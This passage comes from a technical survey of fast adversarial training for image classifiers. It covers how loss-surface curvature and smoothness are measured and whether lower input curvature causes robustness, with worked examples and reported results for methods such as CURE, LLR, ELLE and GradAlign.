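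*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from language models, derives a bound on the linear formula's error that applies equally to images. If the gradient g changes by at most β per unit of distance, the true maximum loss for a budget of ε differs from the linear prediction, L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, by at most ½βnε², where n is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at a budget of 8/255 the error is at most about 1.5β. Doubling the budget doubles the predicted rise in loss but quadruples the possible error.

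This explanation fits the results at different budgets. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the fast methods and ten-step PGD performed almost equally well up to 6/255. On ImageNet at 2/255, plain FGSM training reached 42.1% robust accuracy and adding GradAlign gave 41.4%, so straightening the loss surface further did not help. At larger budgets on CIFAR-10, FGSM trailed ten-step PGD even with GradAlign, by 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 points at 16/255. If curvature also explains the poor results on PathMNIST, the loss must curve more around those medical images than around CIFAR-10 images at the same budget.

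*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) tried to fix the problem by training on the second-order formula itself. Maximising the formula exactly is NP-hard, because the best change to one pixel can depend on the changes to all the others, so *SOAR* minimises an upper bound instead. When a network is very confident, both the gradient and the Hessian are close to zero at the image, even if the loss rises steeply further out, so *SOAR* computes its penalty at a slightly perturbed image. The resulting networks resisted PGD well but were vulnerable to AutoAttack.

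### Training on a quadratic upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the single-step attack but change the loss that the network minimises at the point it finds. Their bound uses the curvature of cross-entropy as a function of the network's scores, which is much easier to handle than its curvature as a function of the pixels. Write f for the scores on the clean image and f′ for the scores on the attacked one. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and its Hessian with respect to them never has a norm above ½. It follows that

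L(f′) ≤ L(f) + (f′ − f) · ∇L(f) + ¼‖f′ − f‖²

The trainer minimises the right-hand side. Its gradient term takes little compute because ∇L(f) is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). The last term penalises any large change in the scores, including one that makes the network more confident of the correct class. It therefore reduces the benefit of making the attacked image easier to classify than the clean one.

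These are some of You and Lee's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Robust, usual loss (%) | Robust, upper bound (%) | Clean, usual loss (%) | Clean, upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 45.17 | 47.00 | 81.21 | 80.76 |
| GradAlign | 45.75 | 47.33 | 82.93 | 79.75 |
| ELLE-A | 43.52 | 45.51 | 82.14 | 77.60 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.34 | 38.48 | 84.32 | 71.13 |
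| PGD, 10 steps | 48.33 | 49.91 | 81.53 | 80.24 |

Most methods gained 1.5 to 2 points of robust accuracy and lost some clean accuracy. N-FGSM training took 0.70 hours with the bound and 0.58 without it, compared with 2.34 hours for PGD. A second version, which gradually returns to the usual loss during training, generally gave smaller robustness gains but kept more of the clean accuracy.

The bound applies only at the point the attack found, not across the rest of the budget, so it can't make up for an attack that misses the worst point. PGD training searches much more thoroughly than N-FGSM, yet it gains almost as much from the bound. This suggests that the new loss helps mainly by limiting how much the scores can change, which is useful however good the attack is. You and Lee also found that networks trained with the bound generally had lower input curvature.

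FGSM-RS lost almost five points of robust accuracy and thirteen of clean accuracy. You and Lee attribute this to its poor-quality attacks, which would make the loss smooth in the wrong places. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same combination improved robust accuracy from 45.2% to 46.7% on a wider network.

The gains are somewhat uncertain. The results come without standard deviations, and in a separate comparison of budgets, N-FGSM with the usual loss scored 48.98% at 8/255, almost four points above the figure in the table, although the settings were supposedly the same. That difference is twice the gain from the bound. In the comparison of budgets, the bound improved N-FGSM by 2.7 points at 4/255 but only 0.9 at 16/255. You and Lee expected this decline because the bound becomes looser as the scores move further apart.

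### Why training starts with a nearly straight surface

A network with random weights already has fairly consistent input gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved this for a network with one layer of convolutional filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image and applies a ReLU, so it is "on" when the sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The image affects the direction of the input gradient only by determining which filters are on at which patches. Random noise therefore changes this direction only where it switches a filter on or off.

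Their lemma concerns gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It assumes random Gaussian weights, no biases, and a very large number of filters and patches. Under these assumptions, the alignment equals the probability that a filter which is on for the clean patch stays on for the noisy one, with larger filters counting for more. The noise is as likely to raise a filter's sum as to lower it, so a filter that is on stays on at least half the time, and the alignment is at least 0.5 however large the budget.

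For small budgets the lemma gives a much better bound:

alignment ≥ 1 − √2 · ( E[ exp( −(w · z / ‖w‖)² / ε² ) ] )^½

Here w is a filter and z is a patch. When ε is small compared with the typical size of w · z / ‖w‖, the noise is rarely strong enough to switch a filter off, so the exponential is close to zero and the alignment is close to one. In simulations with budgets up to 0.1 (about 25/255), the alignment and its lower bounds stayed between 0.7 and 1.

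The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but they seem to behave similarly. A ResNet-18 began training with an alignment of 0.85. For most of FGSM training at 8/255, one step found nearly as high a loss as PGD did. Until the network collapsed, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, whereas in the two-input example above, the true maximum was twice the FGSM loss.

### Why the surface should stay straight

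The lemma applies to random weights, and training soon changes them. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the alignment was about 0.95 just before the collapse, higher than at the start. The linear account doesn't explain why the alignment stayed so high for more than twenty epochs.

Shrinking the gradient could even make the problem worse. For short steps, Teymourian and colleagues show that the loss of alignment is approximately

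1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) · ( ‖(Hv)⊥‖ / ‖g‖ )²

where α is the length of the step, v is its direction, and (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv at right angles to the gradient. What matters is the curvature relative to the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 37 in an adversarially trained Swin Transformer and 3,892 in an ordinary one. If the gradient shrinks a hundredfold and the curvature doesn't shrink with it, the gradient direction will change much more from one point to the next.

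The training loss doesn't require the curvature to shrink. To second order, the loss at the FGSM point is

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs, with s = sign(g)

Training can lower this by making the gradient smaller, which makes the network more robust. It can also make sᵀHs strongly negative, as in the x − 2x² example, which gives the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described. Both options are available from the first epoch, but FGSM training at 8/255 produces a robust network for about twenty epochs before gradient masking appears.

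## How are smoothness and curvature measured?

Researchers measure how straight a loss surface is by comparing the loss, or its gradient, at an image with the loss or gradient at nearby points. The measures differ in which points they use and how much computation they take, and they can give conflicting results for the same network. The measures are simple enough to calculate by hand for the two-input example from the previous section. The loss is L = x₁ + 2x₂², its gradient is (1, 4x₂), the attacker starts at the origin, and ε = 0.5. FGSM reaches a loss of 0.5, half the true maximum.

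### The input Hessian

Moving the image along an eigenvector of the input Hessian H changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the rate of change. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4 (along x₂) and 0 (along x₁).

For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns. Multiplying it by a single vector v takes far less work than computing all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate the product with two gradients:

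Hv ≈ ( ∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x) ) / h

Here h is a small step. Power iteration uses such products to find the largest eigenvalue:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute Hv and rescale it to length 1. The result is the new v.
3. Repeat until v stops changing. The eigenvalue is then v · Hv.

Each round stretches the part of v that lies along the top eigenvector more than the rest, so v gradually turns toward that eigenvector. A round takes one extra gradient with the formula above, or roughly two backward passes with exact differentiation, according to *Taming Curvature* (2026). Several rounds are usually needed, because in 3,072 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and the top eigenvector is typically only about 0.02.

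*Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) warns that power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative. The sign matters because upward curvature makes FGSM underestimate the maximum, while downward curvature can make it overshoot. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) leaves ∇L(x) out of its version of the formula, which is correct only where the gradient at the image is zero. Otherwise, for a small h, one round of power iteration returns little more than the direction of the gradient.

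The curvature profile is the full list of eigenvalues in order of size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed it for 100 test images and averaged the results. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, which the top eigenvalue alone can't show. Building H column by column takes 3,072 extra gradients per image. The Lanczos algorithm can find just the largest few eigenvalues with far fewer Hessian-vector products, and *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) uses it this way on input Hessians.

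The Frobenius norm summarises the whole profile in one number, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Random vectors give an estimate of it, because

‖H‖²_F = E‖Hz‖²

when the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers. In the example, Hz is (0, 4z₂), so the average of ‖Hz‖² is 16 and the norm is 4. Single draws vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 23 around that average of 16, because everything depends on one eigenvalue. The norm also hides how the curvature is spread out. One eigenvalue of 4 and 3,072 eigenvalues of 0.07 give the same result.

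### Linearity across the budget

The Hessian describes the surface very close to the image, but a one-step attack relies on the gradient across the whole perturbation budget. Gradient alignment covers that larger region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it as the average of

cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

where each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout the budget, and a value near 0 means that gradients at nearby points are almost at right angles. Each noise draw takes one extra gradient. In the example, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 16η₂²), and its average is ½ · arcsinh(2), or about 0.72.

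The cosine does not measure changes in the gradient's length. If L = x − x² and ε = 0.4, gradient alignment at x = 0 is exactly 1, although the loss at x = ε is 0.24 and the linear formula gives 0.4. This is harmless for FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs and still finds the maximum. A more serious weakness is that the pixels with the largest gradients dominate the cosine. Many small gradient entries could change sign without affecting it much, even though FGSM moves those pixels by the full ε too.

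Random noise also hardly moves the image in the directions an attacker would choose. It typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.6ε along any fixed direction, while a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε can move the image by up to √3072 · ε, or about 55ε, along a single direction. If the loss curves mainly in a direction an attacker would choose, gradient alignment can stay high while one-step attacks miss the maximum.

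Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, look for the worst case instead. Their measure is the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x) · δ |

In the example, the error of the linear approximation is 2δ₂², which reaches 0.5 at the edge of the budget. The measure γ limits how much an attack can achieve, since no perturbation δ within the budget can change the loss by more than |∇L(x) · δ| + γ. A method called LLR uses γ as a training penalty.

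Finding γ requires a search, for which Qin and colleagues used 50 PGD steps. The search can only underestimate γ, and a loss surface jagged enough to make a gradient attack fail may make this search fail too. γ also includes errors where the true loss is lower than predicted, while Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε), from the previous section, counts only those where it is higher.

A version that needs less computation checks the error at a single point. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) uses the FGSM perturbation as that point, which takes one extra forward pass. In the example, the error at that point is zero because FGSM doesn't move x₂ and the loss is linear along x₁.

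ELLE avoids input gradients altogether. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, draw two random points a and b within the budget and a random point c = (1 − t)a + tb on the segment between them. They then compute the gap

| L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b) |

The gap is zero on a straight surface. On a smooth one, it is approximately ½t(1 − t) times the size of the second derivative along b − a. ELLE uses the squared gap as its training penalty.

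ELLE's measure needs only three forward passes, and training with it as a penalty is much faster than training with GradAlign or LLR, which have to differentiate through a gradient. In the example, the average gap is 1/18, or 0.056, about a ninth of the worst-case error. Like gradient alignment, the measure depends on random directions. It also has no natural scale, so Teymourian and colleagues had to shift and rescale its logarithm to show it in the same plot as other measures.

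### Measures that use the attack's own steps

A direct way to check FGSM is to compare its perturbation with the one PGD finds. In the example, FGSM gives (0.5, 0) and PGD with a random start ends at (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5). Either way, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations is 0.71. This comparison requires a full PGD run for each image.

A low cosine doesn't always mean FGSM has failed. Two PGD runs that end at the two corners have a cosine of 0, although both reach the maximum. Mądry and colleagues found many such maxima around real images, far apart but with nearly equal losses, so it is safer to compare the losses as well as the directions.

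PertAlign, the measure Teymourian and colleagues introduced along with SORA, needs no extra passes. It is the cosine between the gradient at the start of the attack step and the gradient at the end:

PertAlign = cos( ∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + αv) )

Here x′ is the image plus its random start, α is the step size, and v is usually the sign of the gradient at x′. Training already computes both gradients, as it does for SORA's step-size rule.

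The previous section's formula for the loss of alignment applies to PertAlign and can be derived as follows. If g is the first gradient, the second is g + αHv to first order. The part of αHv parallel to g changes the gradient's length, and the perpendicular part, α(Hv)⊥, tilts it by an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. The cosine of a small angle is about 1 minus half the angle's square, so 1 − PertAlign is about half the square of the tilt angle.

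This holds only for short steps. Suppose the attack in the example starts from x₂ = 0.1. With α = 0.05, the formula gives 0.015 and the true value is 0.013. With α = 0.5, the formula gives 1.49 and the true value is 0.30. PertAlign is still well defined at full step size, but one can't use it to estimate the curvature.

In one FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3775, and accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at about batch 3825. With the usual batches of 128 images, PertAlign gave about an eighth of an epoch of warning. In their plots, gradient alignment starts to fall at the same batch and ELLE's error starts to rise at about the same time, although they write that PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures. PertAlign's advantage over those two is that it takes almost no computation.

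The table gives each measure's value in the example and the computation it requires for a CIFAR-10 image, not counting the gradient that FGSM already computes.

| Measure | Extra computation per image | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 1 gradient per round | 4 |
| Curvature profile | 3,072 gradients | 4 and 0 |
| Frobenius norm | 1 gradient per random vector | 4 |
| Gradient alignment | 1 gradient per noise draw | 0.72 |
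| Worst-case linearity error | about 50 gradients | 0.5 |
| Linearity error at the FGSM point | 1 forward pass | 0 |
| ELLE's gap (average) | 3 forward passes | 0.056 |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | 10 gradients for PGD-10 | 0.71 |
| PertAlign, starting at the origin | none | 1 |
| PertAlign, random start, step of 0.5 (average) | none | 0.83 |

A perfectly straight surface would also give two of these values, the 0 at the FGSM point and the 1 for PertAlign at the origin, but here FGSM finds only half the maximum loss.

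### ReLU networks and the size of the step

Many of the networks in these experiments use ReLU units, which make the class scores piecewise linear in the pixels. Within each piece, the second derivative of the scores is zero. The scores bend only at the boundaries between pieces, where a unit switches on or off.

The loss still has some curvature within a piece, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. Qin and colleagues give a formula for this part:

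JᵀSJ, with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

J holds the gradients of the scores with respect to the pixels, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. The matrix approximates the Hessian for smooth networks and equals it inside one piece of a ReLU network. It has no negative eigenvalues and, with ten classes, at most nine positive ones. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network therefore never shows the downward bending of the loss that makes FGSM overshoot, which comes entirely from the kinks between pieces.

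Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a reason to prefer a finite step h to the exact derivative, which is that a finite step can cross kinks in the loss. But the measured curvature then depends on h. Suppose the slope of the loss is 1 up to a distance of 0.02 from the image and 5 beyond it. A step of 0.01 gives a curvature of zero, 0.03 (about 8/255) gives 133, and 0.3 gives 13. Curvature values from papers that use different steps therefore aren't comparable. For FGSM, the most relevant step is one close to the perturbation budget.

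*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas et al., 2022) avoids the problem by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation of it. The second derivative then exists everywhere, but its size near a former kink depends on how sharply the softplus bends.

### Confident predictions look flat

A network can appear to have a flat loss surface just because it is confident. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin m between the correct score and the other one:

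L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

If the network gives the correct class probability p, the slope with respect to m has size 1 − p and the second derivative is p(1 − p). When p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the slope falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and the second derivative from 0.09 to 0.001. Rescaling the scores alone can produce this rise in confidence.

Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient:

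C(x) = ‖H‖ / ( ‖∇L(x)‖ + c )

‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the two-class case, the ratio of the second derivative to the slope is p, so it barely changes as confidence grows. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) relates robustness to the curvature of the margin instead of the loss. The margin is the difference between class scores, so its curvature can be small even when the individual scores curve strongly.

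Normalising makes a large difference. On CIFAR-100 test images, the average Hessian norm was 6,062 for an ordinary network and 501 for an adversarially trained one, a twelvefold difference. Normalised curvature differed only fourfold, at 271 and 64, so much of the adversarially trained network's apparent flatness came from smaller gradients. Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradient and Hessian norms were over ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by only 2% to 15%. The gap in norms probably arises because networks are far more confident about images they have trained on.

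The ratio can become very large for images where the gradient is nearly zero, for instance at a peak of the loss. A few such images can dominate an average.

### Averages and surface plots

Most published values are averages over images, and often over random noise. An average gradient alignment of 0.95 could mean that every image has an alignment of 0.95, or that one image in twenty has an alignment of 0 and the rest have an alignment of 1. One-step attacks would work well on every image in the first case and might fail on 5% of them in the second. Percentiles would help distinguish the two cases. Averaging over noise also hides variation around a single image. In the two-input example, the cosine ranges from 1 down to 0.45 within the same budget.

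Plots of the loss surface are popular but easy to overinterpret, because they show the loss on a plane through one image and so cover only two directions out of 3,072. Qin and colleagues use an adversarial direction and a random one, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the direction that leads straight to the decision boundary and a random one. Such plots can show that a surface is jagged, but since the random direction will almost certainly miss the few directions of high curvature, a smooth plot is weak evidence that the surface is smooth.

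### Curvature in the weights is something else

Much of the literature on "flat" and "sharp" networks concerns the Hessian with respect to the weights. This Hessian describes how the training loss changes as the weights change, whereas the input Hessian describes how the loss on one image changes as the image changes. *PyHessian* (2019), a widely used tool, computes the weight Hessian's eigenvalues by power iteration, the same method used for inputs, and also estimates its trace and full spectrum.

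The loss's curvature in the weights can change while its curvature in the input stays the same. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, has output abx and loss ½(abx − y)², and fits the point x = 1, y = 1 exactly. With a = b = 1, the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian is a² + b² = 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output is the same for every x, but the eigenvalue is about 100. The second derivative with respect to x is (ab)² = 1 in both cases. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) notes that deep networks allow the same rescaling, and that growing confidence can also drive the weight Hessian to zero. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) cites this sensitivity to rescaling as a reason to measure sharpness in the inputs instead.

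Weight curvature and input curvature are related. A network's first layer multiplies its weights by the pixels, so a small change to those weights can have much the same effect as a small change to the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training that lowers weight curvature also lowers input curvature.

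*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures the curvature of the decision boundary, the set of images on which two classes tie for the highest score. This curvature differs from measures based on the loss because multiplying all the scores by ten can change those measures but doesn't move the boundary.

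## Does a flatter loss surface cause robustness?

A "flat" loss surface can be one with a gentle slope or one with little curvature. These properties are different, since a steep plane has no curvature. Robust networks tend to have both small input gradients and low input curvature, so measuring these networks alone can't show which of the two makes them robust, or whether both are side effects of something else. To find out, researchers have lowered the curvature without adversarial training and checked whether the networks became more robust.

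### Adversarial training straightens the surface

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first detailed case that low curvature causes robustness. They took a ResNet-18 already trained normally on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a network's answer. Starting from a trained network let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run. After fine-tuning, the large eigenvalues of the input Hessian were much smaller. They found the same on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos.

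On a straighter loss surface, a weak attack should do nearly as well as a strong one. At a budget of 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under one-step FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD-20. The fine-tuned network classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20. It was much harder to fool, and taking more than one step no longer helped an attacker much.

### How curvature limits the smallest perturbation

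Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved a theorem that relates curvature to the size of the smallest perturbation that fools a network. It covers a problem with two classes and treats the second-order formula for the loss as exact. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the network gets the image wrong, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian (assumed not to be negative), and u the corresponding eigenvector of length 1. If r is the smallest perturbation that fools the network, measured by its ordinary Euclidean length (the l2 norm), then

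(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 )

A perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a through the slope and ½νa² through the curvature. To fool the network, the total rise must reach c, so solving ‖g‖a + ½νa² = c for a gives the lower bound on the left-hand side. The upper bound comes from moving the image along u, in whichever direction the loss slopes upwards. The loss then rises by exactly |g·u|a + ½νa², which reaches c at the distance on the right-hand side. This perturbation fools the network, so the smallest perturbation that does so can't be longer.

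The table gives some values for c = 1. The upper bound assumes a cosine of 0.90 between g and u, the average Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured after adversarial fine-tuning. The average before fine-tuning was 0.43.

| Curvature ν | Lower bound, ‖g‖ = 1 | Upper bound, ‖g‖ = 1 | Lower bound, ‖g‖ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

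With the gradient and the margin c held fixed, the more curvature there is, the smaller the perturbation needed to change the network's prediction. The last column shows that the effect of the gradient depends on the curvature. Halving the gradient doubles the safe distance when the surface has no curvature, but increases it by only about a tenth when ν is 12. A network therefore gains most when both the gradient and the curvature are small.

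The theorem doesn't show that lowering the curvature of a real network will make it more robust, because training may also change the gradient and the margin. The second-order formula may also be inaccurate at the distances that attackers use.

### CURE: penalising curvature directly

To test whether low curvature is the cause or a by-product, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds this penalty to the loss on clean images:

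‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is the sign of the input gradient, rescaled to length 1, and h is the step length. For short steps, the penalty is approximately h²‖Hz‖², so it measures curvature only in the direction z. Penalising random directions would be inefficient because only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues of H are large, whereas the gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature.

One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks fine-tuned for 20 epochs using CURE. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a PGD-20 attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

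| Network and measure | Ordinary training (%) | CURE (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |

During fine-tuning, curvature fell as robust accuracy rose. The Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian fell too, although the penalty covers only one direction per image. The final curvature profile was very similar to that of an adversarially fine-tuned network.

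CURE's robustness is real. The WideResNet kept 41.1% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, and SPSA, which doesn't use gradients, was a weaker attack, leaving 44.5%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released networks, the WideResNet scored 38.5% and the ResNet-18 33.7%. These drops of 2.9 and 2.6 points are about the same as the drop for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. All of these scores are far below the 73.7% under AutoAttack of the top network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in April 2026, which was trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images.

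CURE trails adversarial training by 4 to 7 points, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues go too far when they conclude that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works, and not a by-product. They suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings might explain the gap, and settings do seem to explain part of it. Qin and colleagues tested the published networks with a stronger attack, which used 200 steps and 20 restarts and targeted each wrong class in turn. CURE scored 37.6% and adversarial training 44.5%. When they retrained both methods with the same network and learning-rate schedule, the scores rose to 45.4% and 48.8%, which roughly halved the gap.

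### How CURE differs from FGSM training

CURE also resembles adversarial training, because it uses nearly the same altered images as FGSM training. The point x + hz lies in exactly the direction of the FGSM attack. With h = 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, each input moves by 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 7/255, which is almost the whole budget. (The paper gives its pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255, but each input would then move by only 0.027 of a brightness level, so the 0-to-1 scale is probably right.)

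But the two methods use those images differently. FGSM training lowers the loss at the altered image, which it can do by bending the loss surface downwards between the two images, and this produces gradient masking. CURE penalises any change in the gradient between the two images, so it discourages bending in either direction. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 ends with no robustness, while CURE reaches around 40% with the same direction and about the same distance. So low curvature matters for fast adversarial training at least because it keeps a single gradient step informative.

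It is harder to tell from CURE whether low curvature also produces the robustness, because CURE's penalty depends on the size of the gradient. If training shrinks all the input gradients tenfold, the difference between any two also shrinks tenfold. The penalty squares that difference, so it falls a hundredfold, even though the surface bends as much as before relative to its slope.

### LLR: penalising the worst departure from a straight line

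LLR, the method of Qin and colleagues, adds two terms to the loss on clean images. The first is the worst-case linearity error γ from the previous section. The second is |∇L · δ|, the size of the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the point δ where that error is largest.

With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LLR reached 52.8% robust accuracy under the strongest attack Qin and colleagues used, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training. Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, against the reported 52.81%. Of the 49 published networks they tested, this was the only one whose robust accuracy wasn't lower than reported.

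On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR scored 47.0% and adversarial training scored 39.7%. LLR used two search steps per image instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The scores come from a weaker attack on 1,000 images, because targeting each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, both methods scored about 6%, and LLR was 13 points less accurate on clean images.

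Qin and colleagues ran an experiment with very short searches, which is more relevant to one-step training. They gave adversarial training and LLR the same number of search steps, and dropped LLR's gradient term so that it penalised only the linearity error γ. With two steps, adversarial training gave 0.0% robust accuracy and LLR gave 44.5%. With one step, adversarial training again gave 0.0%, and LLR gave only 1.6%. A penalty on non-linearity can thus make a weak search useful, but only if the search is good enough to find where the surface bends.

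Adding the gradient term to LLR's linearity penalty raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet. Still, most of LLR's robustness comes from the linearity penalty alone, which looks like strong evidence that straightness is what matters.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, because with cross-entropy a straight loss surface usually has a gentle slope too. Qin and colleagues proved that, apart from an error in their quadratic approximation,

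|∇L · δ| ≤ √(2γ/p)

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The reason is that cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. If a perturbation changes the scores a lot, the loss follows that curve and departs from a straight line. The linearity error can therefore stay small only if the scores barely change, unless the network is extremely confident.

With two classes and p = 0.9, the margin between the scores is about 2.2. If a perturbation lowers the margin by Δ, the linearity error is about ½p(1 − p)Δ², or 0.045Δ². This error stays below 0.01 only if Δ stays below about 0.47. An attacker would have to lower the margin by about 2.2 to change the network's answer, so a network that meets this error bound is robust on this image. In this case a straight enough loss surface does guarantee robustness, but it does so by limiting the slope of the scores with respect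 to the pixels.

### Lowering curvature without lowering the gradient

Srinivas and colleagues came closest to separating the two properties. Their low-curvature networks replace ReLU with a softplus whose sharpness is trainable and penalised in the training loss. The networks also limit how much each layer can stretch its input, because stretching amplifies the curvature of the layers after it. Neither change uses adversarial examples or penalises the input gradient.

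They compared these networks with several alternatives on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18. The table gives the average gradient size, the normalised curvature (the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient), and the accuracy under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.1.

| Training method | Gradient size | Normalised curvature | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6 |
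| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial training, 3 steps | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7 |

Two methods cut the normalised curvature to about a quarter of its original value and left the gradient nearly unchanged, but they added only 2.1 and 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Halving the gradient added more than 23 points. Results were similar under a stronger attack from the AutoAttack set, with robust accuracy of 22.1% for the ordinary network, 23.7% for the low-curvature one and 50.3% for the one trained with a gradient penalty.

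In this experiment, CURE shrank the gradient exactly as much as the gradient penalty did, reduced normalised curvature by less, and reached almost the same robust accuracy. This suggests that much of CURE's benefit comes from smaller gradients, at least at this budget.

Low curvature did help once the gradient was small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. This pattern is consistent with the second-order formula, in which the contribution of curvature grows with the square of the distance. It also agrees with the theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in which low curvature and a small gradient each make the other more useful.

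These budgets are very small, though. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each pixel by less than half a brightness level, whereas the usual budget of 8/255 allows a total length of up to 1.7. Curvature could matter much more at that distance, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Srinivas and colleagues had expected more from low curvature. They proved a bound on how far a perturbation δ can raise the loss, which is approximately

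‖δ‖ · ‖∇L‖ · (1 + ½‖δ‖C)

where C is the normalised curvature. If one puts in the averages from the table, the low-curvature design should reduce the largest possible rise to about a third of its original value. Robust accuracy rose by only two points. The bound assumes that the perturbation meets the highest curvature all the way, which probably overstates what curvature contributes over such short distances, and averages over all images may say little about the ones that an attacker only just manages to change.

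### Activation functions with less curvature

A simpler way to lower curvature is to change the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. In a network with one hidden layer, the input Hessian is proportional to the activation's second derivative σ″, so a less curved activation should produce a less curved loss surface. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD, where activations with higher curvature led to larger top eigenvalues of the input Hessian.

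They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the function x · sigmoid(βx), known as Swish. It is a straight line when β is 0 and approaches ReLU as β grows, and its largest second derivative is β/2. These are the accuracies under PGD at the end of training:

| β | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images (%) | Robust accuracy, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
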